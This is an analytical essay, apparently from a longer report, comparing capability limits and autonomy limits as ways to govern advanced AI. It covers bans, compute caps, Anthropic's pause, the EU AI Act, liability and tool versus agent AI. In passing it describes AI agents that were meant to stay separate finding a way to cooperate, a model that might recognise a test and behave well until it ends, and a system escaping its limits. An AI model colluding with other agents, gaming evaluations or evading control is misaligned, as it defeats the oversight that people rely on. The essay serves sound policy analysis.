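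Miotti's favourite precedent, nuclear arms control, also offers evidence both for and against a ban. People once doubted that countries would cooperate to control nuclear weapons, yet no country has used one in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world survived those failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a ban would fail the first time a country broke it. That is why *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, calls for strict enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike, but such a strike could start the kind of war that a treaty ought to prevent.

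A temporary ban could also lead developers to skip intermediate systems from which they might have learned. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year ban on large training runs, the first run afterwards could be 32 times as large as the last one before the ban. A treaty could avoid this by also limiting chip production, but it would then need to cover many more people who have no interest in superintelligence.

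### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to AGI, which the essay defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, rather than limit capability in general. A brilliant system for designing proteins could still be allowed, as could a general assistant that needed close supervision.

Governments would first measure the computing power developers use to train and run large models, then set hard caps on both. The cap on training is meant to stop a system from becoming too powerful, and the cap on running it is meant to stop it from operating too fast. The second cap would help supervisors even if the system were already very capable, because a slower system would give them more time to respond. Aguirre suggests building the limits into the chips, much as phone makers build security into phones.

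The other two parts of the plan depend more directly on the combination of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for an exemption. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone built them.

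This avoids much of Kaplan's complaint about losing vaccines, but it makes enforcement harder. Inspectors can count chips, whereas autonomy depends on how a company sets up its model. A developer could train a general and highly intelligent model with little autonomy, get the exemption, and sell the model to customers who connect it to all their systems. This is partly why Aguirre caps computing power, so the plan still relies on limiting capability where inspectors can't check autonomy.

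### Anthropic's pauses

Companies can also slow down without a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, while smaller experiments continued. Anthropic had also paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

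Only the delay to pretraining limits capability. The halt on releases addresses what customers might do with the models, and the 14-day wait limits how soon Anthropic delegates its own research to them. The company seems to take seriously several views of where the danger lies.

The six-week delay may not change much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small figure makes sense because Anthropic's researchers are still running experiments and its competitors haven't promised to wait.

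Critics can fairly call the pause symbolic, since the estimate is that it delays the frontier by only a few days. The same estimate makes the pause look like a good trade-off for Anthropic, which gets six weeks to work on security. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how the company uses the six weeks. The estimate is stronger evidence against relying on one company than against pausing, because if a pause bound every leading developer, none of them would keep advancing the frontier in the meantime.

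### Rules that keep people in charge

People who worry more about autonomy than capability would rather regulate how organisations use AI. The European Union's AI Act does this for a list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For some kinds of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

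This rule is much better than one that requires only a signature, and most of it is consistent with Bainbridge's work on automation. But it can't guarantee that the overseer will pay attention or understand a more capable system.

The duty also hasn't taken effect. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. By then companies will be using systems that didn't exist when legislators wrote the rules.

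Even without the delay, the oversight duty would have done little about the incidents of 2026. The Act exempts military uses and most research before release, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include testing whether a model can hack. Another part of the Act, based on capability, is more relevant to those incidents. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and requires that developer to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

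The strongest example for the autonomy view is nuclear weapons, which are a matter for diplomacy. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Both countries gave up very little in the agreement, because neither had much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement also has no inspections. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its software waits for a person's order, and a government could change that software overnight. The larger gap is that the agreement covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's report of an attack would formally make that decision but might have very little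 real control over it. The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship were in a similar position, though they had more time to find the mistake.

To address this kind of gradual loss, RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle important decisions. If AI systems hold four seats on a nine-member board that decides by majority, no proposal can pass without at least one human vote. One more seat would let them decide everything by themselves. RAND therefore wants organisations to track these groups over time and assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. That assessment seems especially useful because Anthropic's figures on delegation don't show whether organisations could do this. The weakness of a minimum human presence is that the person with the deciding vote may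 follow whatever an AI adviser recommends.

### Liability for what agents do

If companies are liable for what their AI agents do, they have a reason to supervise the agents and can choose how to do it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal considered the case of a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot about a bereavement discount. By the tribunal's account, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

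That case was easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. If a customer's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim might have to work out whether to blame the customer, the company that built the agent or the one that trained the model, and then prove that somebody was careless. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would remove the need to prove carelessness.

The law doesn't always have to make a company pay for all the damage to make review worthwhile. In the earlier example of a trading firm that skipped review, the extra trades earned it $95,000 a day but were expected to cause $500,000 of damage, of which it paid a tenth. If it had to pay more than 19% (95,000 ÷ 500,000), it would do better to go back to reviewing.

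Ordinary liability still gives companies too little reason to prevent an existential catastrophe. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes an accident that could have been far worse, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. If an accident cost the victim $1 million, but the company had also run a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $10 million. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case Weil had in mind. However, someone would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and experts on AI risk disagree by much larger factors than courts are used to.

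### Keeping the capability and removing the agency

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by building systems that are very capable but don't pursue goals in the world. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it with some alternatives. The driver decides whether to follow it. A "tool" AI would treat every problem this way, calculating which action best achieves some aim and then explaining the action and its likely effects. An "agent" would do the same calculation and carry out the action.

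Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a misleading example, because drivers know what makes a good route. A tool that planned a nation's economy would have to choose which of a million consequences to mention, and choosing well would require understanding what people care about. People would again have to supervise a system more capable than they are. Preventing the system from acting on its own doesn't help much if people do whatever it recommends.

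Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, developed a more elaborate alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, that together could do everything a superintelligence could do. He called this comprehensive AI services. To build a vaccine factory, people might ask several services for designs, use others to look for faults and estimate the cost, and then choose a design themselves. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system that improved itself or had plans for the future.

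Much commercial AI already works somewhat like this, with separate models writing, testing and checking code. But the agents in OpenAI's hacking test were also supposed to work separately, and they found a way to cooperate. Drexler's services would be safer only if they stayed separate, which again depends partly on how capable they are.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose removing the goals too. They describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that could explain what it has observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to express uncertainty, so when the evidence fits several theories, the system spreads its confidence across them. It also learns from what people write without imitating them. If it reads that a company's product is safe, it records only that someone wrote this and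 looks for the best explanation, which might be that the writer wanted to sell the product.

Companies could use the Scientist AI to guard agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. The Scientist AI wouldn't have to be as useful as an agent, because companies could run the two together.

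The limit would have to be extremely strict. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes 3.65 million a year. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the guard let them all through, we should expect three to four catastrophes a year. To bring the yearly risk down to about 0.04%, the guard would have to block any action with more than a one-in-ten-billion chance. These figures are a worst case, because most actions would be much safer than the limit. But it's hard to see how anyone could check that a system estimates such tiny probabilities correctly.

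A Scientist AI also wouldn't protect people from one another. Its owner could ask it which step would best help them seize power, take that step, and ask again. A short program could automate the questions, which would turn the arrangement into an agent.

### Will agents replace tools?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people won't be content with tools for long. One reason is the competitive pressure that the trading firms faced, since an agent doesn't have to wait for a person as a tool does. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's cooling system for Google's data centres recommended settings, which staff put into effect. By 2018 Google had let it control the cooling directly, partly because following the recommendations was too much work.

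Gwern's other reason, which would apply even if speed didn't matter, is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. If a laboratory wants to find the dose above which a drug becomes toxic, and there are 1,024 possibilities, a system that chooses its own experiments can test the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, so it finishes after 10 tests. A system that learns from doses picked at random will typically need hundreds. A system also does better if it can decide which calculations are worth doing and when to look something up. Developers who want the best possible tool will therefore keep giving it more decisions to make.

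Developments so far support Gwern's view, at least commercially. In 2016 hardly anyone had an AI agent, and companies now pay for agents to write code all day.

But choosing the next dose is a very limited form of agency. The system needs no money, no plans for next year and no concern about being switched off after the tenth test. Gwern's argument gives developers a reason to let a system make decisions within a task, but little reason to give it aims of its own outside the task. Training might still produce such aims by accident. Drexler's services could make all the decisions Gwern describes and still stop when the task was finished.

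Google's cooling system also supports this reply. When Google gave it control, the engineers kept it within fixed safety limits and let staff take over at any time, so the agent that replaced the tool had only limited autonomy.

The law can also change which product buyers choose. If an agent earns 10% more than a tool but adds insurance costs equal to 15% of the tool's earnings, the tool is the better purchase. Gwern's argument is strongest where no such law applies, as between rival armies, or where an agent's advantage is much larger than any plausible penalty.

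### Comparing the two kinds of limit

| | Limits on capability | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Chips, electricity and the computing power that developers use | Permissions, records of what agents did, and how many planted errors their supervisors catch |
| Who has to comply | A few chip makers and AI companies, and more people as training gets cheaper | Every organisation that uses agents, including armies |
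| How easily someone can reverse the limit | A government can lift a cap, but nobody can recall a model once copies have spread | A company can loosen or tighten permissions in a day |
| What happens if the diagnosis is wrong | People lose benefits, and simple systems with too much authority remain dangerous | A system that can get round its limits may escape control for good |

Chips are easier to count than an agent's permissions, but they are a rougher guide to danger. OpenAI's research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and behaved much worse, and a cap on computing power would not have distinguished between them. Records of permissions are more relevant, but they don't show whether a company reads its agents' work.

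The number of organisations that have to comply matters most if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. If five companies could build superintelligence and each has a 99% chance of obeying a ban in a given year, the chance that all five obey is about 95%. If 10,000 organisations use agents and each has a 99.9% chance of following the rules on supervision in a given year, we should expect ten to break them every year. That is tolerable if each failure costs a few million dollars, as most have so far, but not if one unsupervised system could take over the world. So limits on autonomy suit dangers that stay local, and limits on capability suit dangers that could spread widely but that only a few companies can create.

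Supporters of a ban often stress the last row of the table. They argue that a mistaken ban would delay new medicines but could be reversed by a future government, whereas a mistaken decision not to ban may leave nobody a second chance. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the ban would work. A ban that most countries obeyed might only change who built superintelligence first. A mistaken ban would also do some lasting harm, because people would die waiting for medicines, and an agency with the power to inspect every large computer in the world might be hard to abolish.

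### Measures that both sides can support

Many measures make sense whether the main danger is superintelligence or handing autonomy to AI systems. Better isolation for tests is probably the clearest example. Someone who fears superintelligence wants isolation to keep such a system in the laboratory, and someone who fears careless delegation can point to how quickly OpenAI restarted its tests. A rule that staff must stop a test when they can't explain an alarm would delay companies somewhat, but it wouldn't require anyone to agree about the future of AI first.

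Measuring computing power also helps with both limiting capability and limiting autonomy. Inspectors enforcing a cap need to know who is training large models, and inspectors worried about autonomy want to know how many agents a company is running. Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 includes emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers, which people could support without accepting its compute cap. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs two months before the attack, so it matters whether people in that position can take their concerns outside the company.

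Both sides can also support keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, making companies pay for the damage their agents do, and practising how to manage without AI. A hospital that runs for a day each year without its AI systems finds out what its staff have forgotten how to do. If the staff cope well, the hospital can switch the systems off in an emergency, whether the problem is a superintelligence or a faulty software update.

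They will still disagree about whether to build much more capable systems, partly because they disagree about whether people will be able to supervise them. Governments could write a rule that depends on the answer. Developers could train a more capable model only if they showed that people, with any help they liked, reliably caught serious errors planted in the current model's work. If Lee, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that control can keep up, the rule would rarely stop anyone. If MIRI is right, the rule would become a ban on training more capable models at about the time MIRI thinks the world needs one.

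The two sides would then have to agree on the test, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on the ban. People can plant only errors they understand, and a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. MIRI would probably say that no current test is good enough, so training should stop until somebody invents one that is. The developers would ask how they could invent it without more capable models to practise on.
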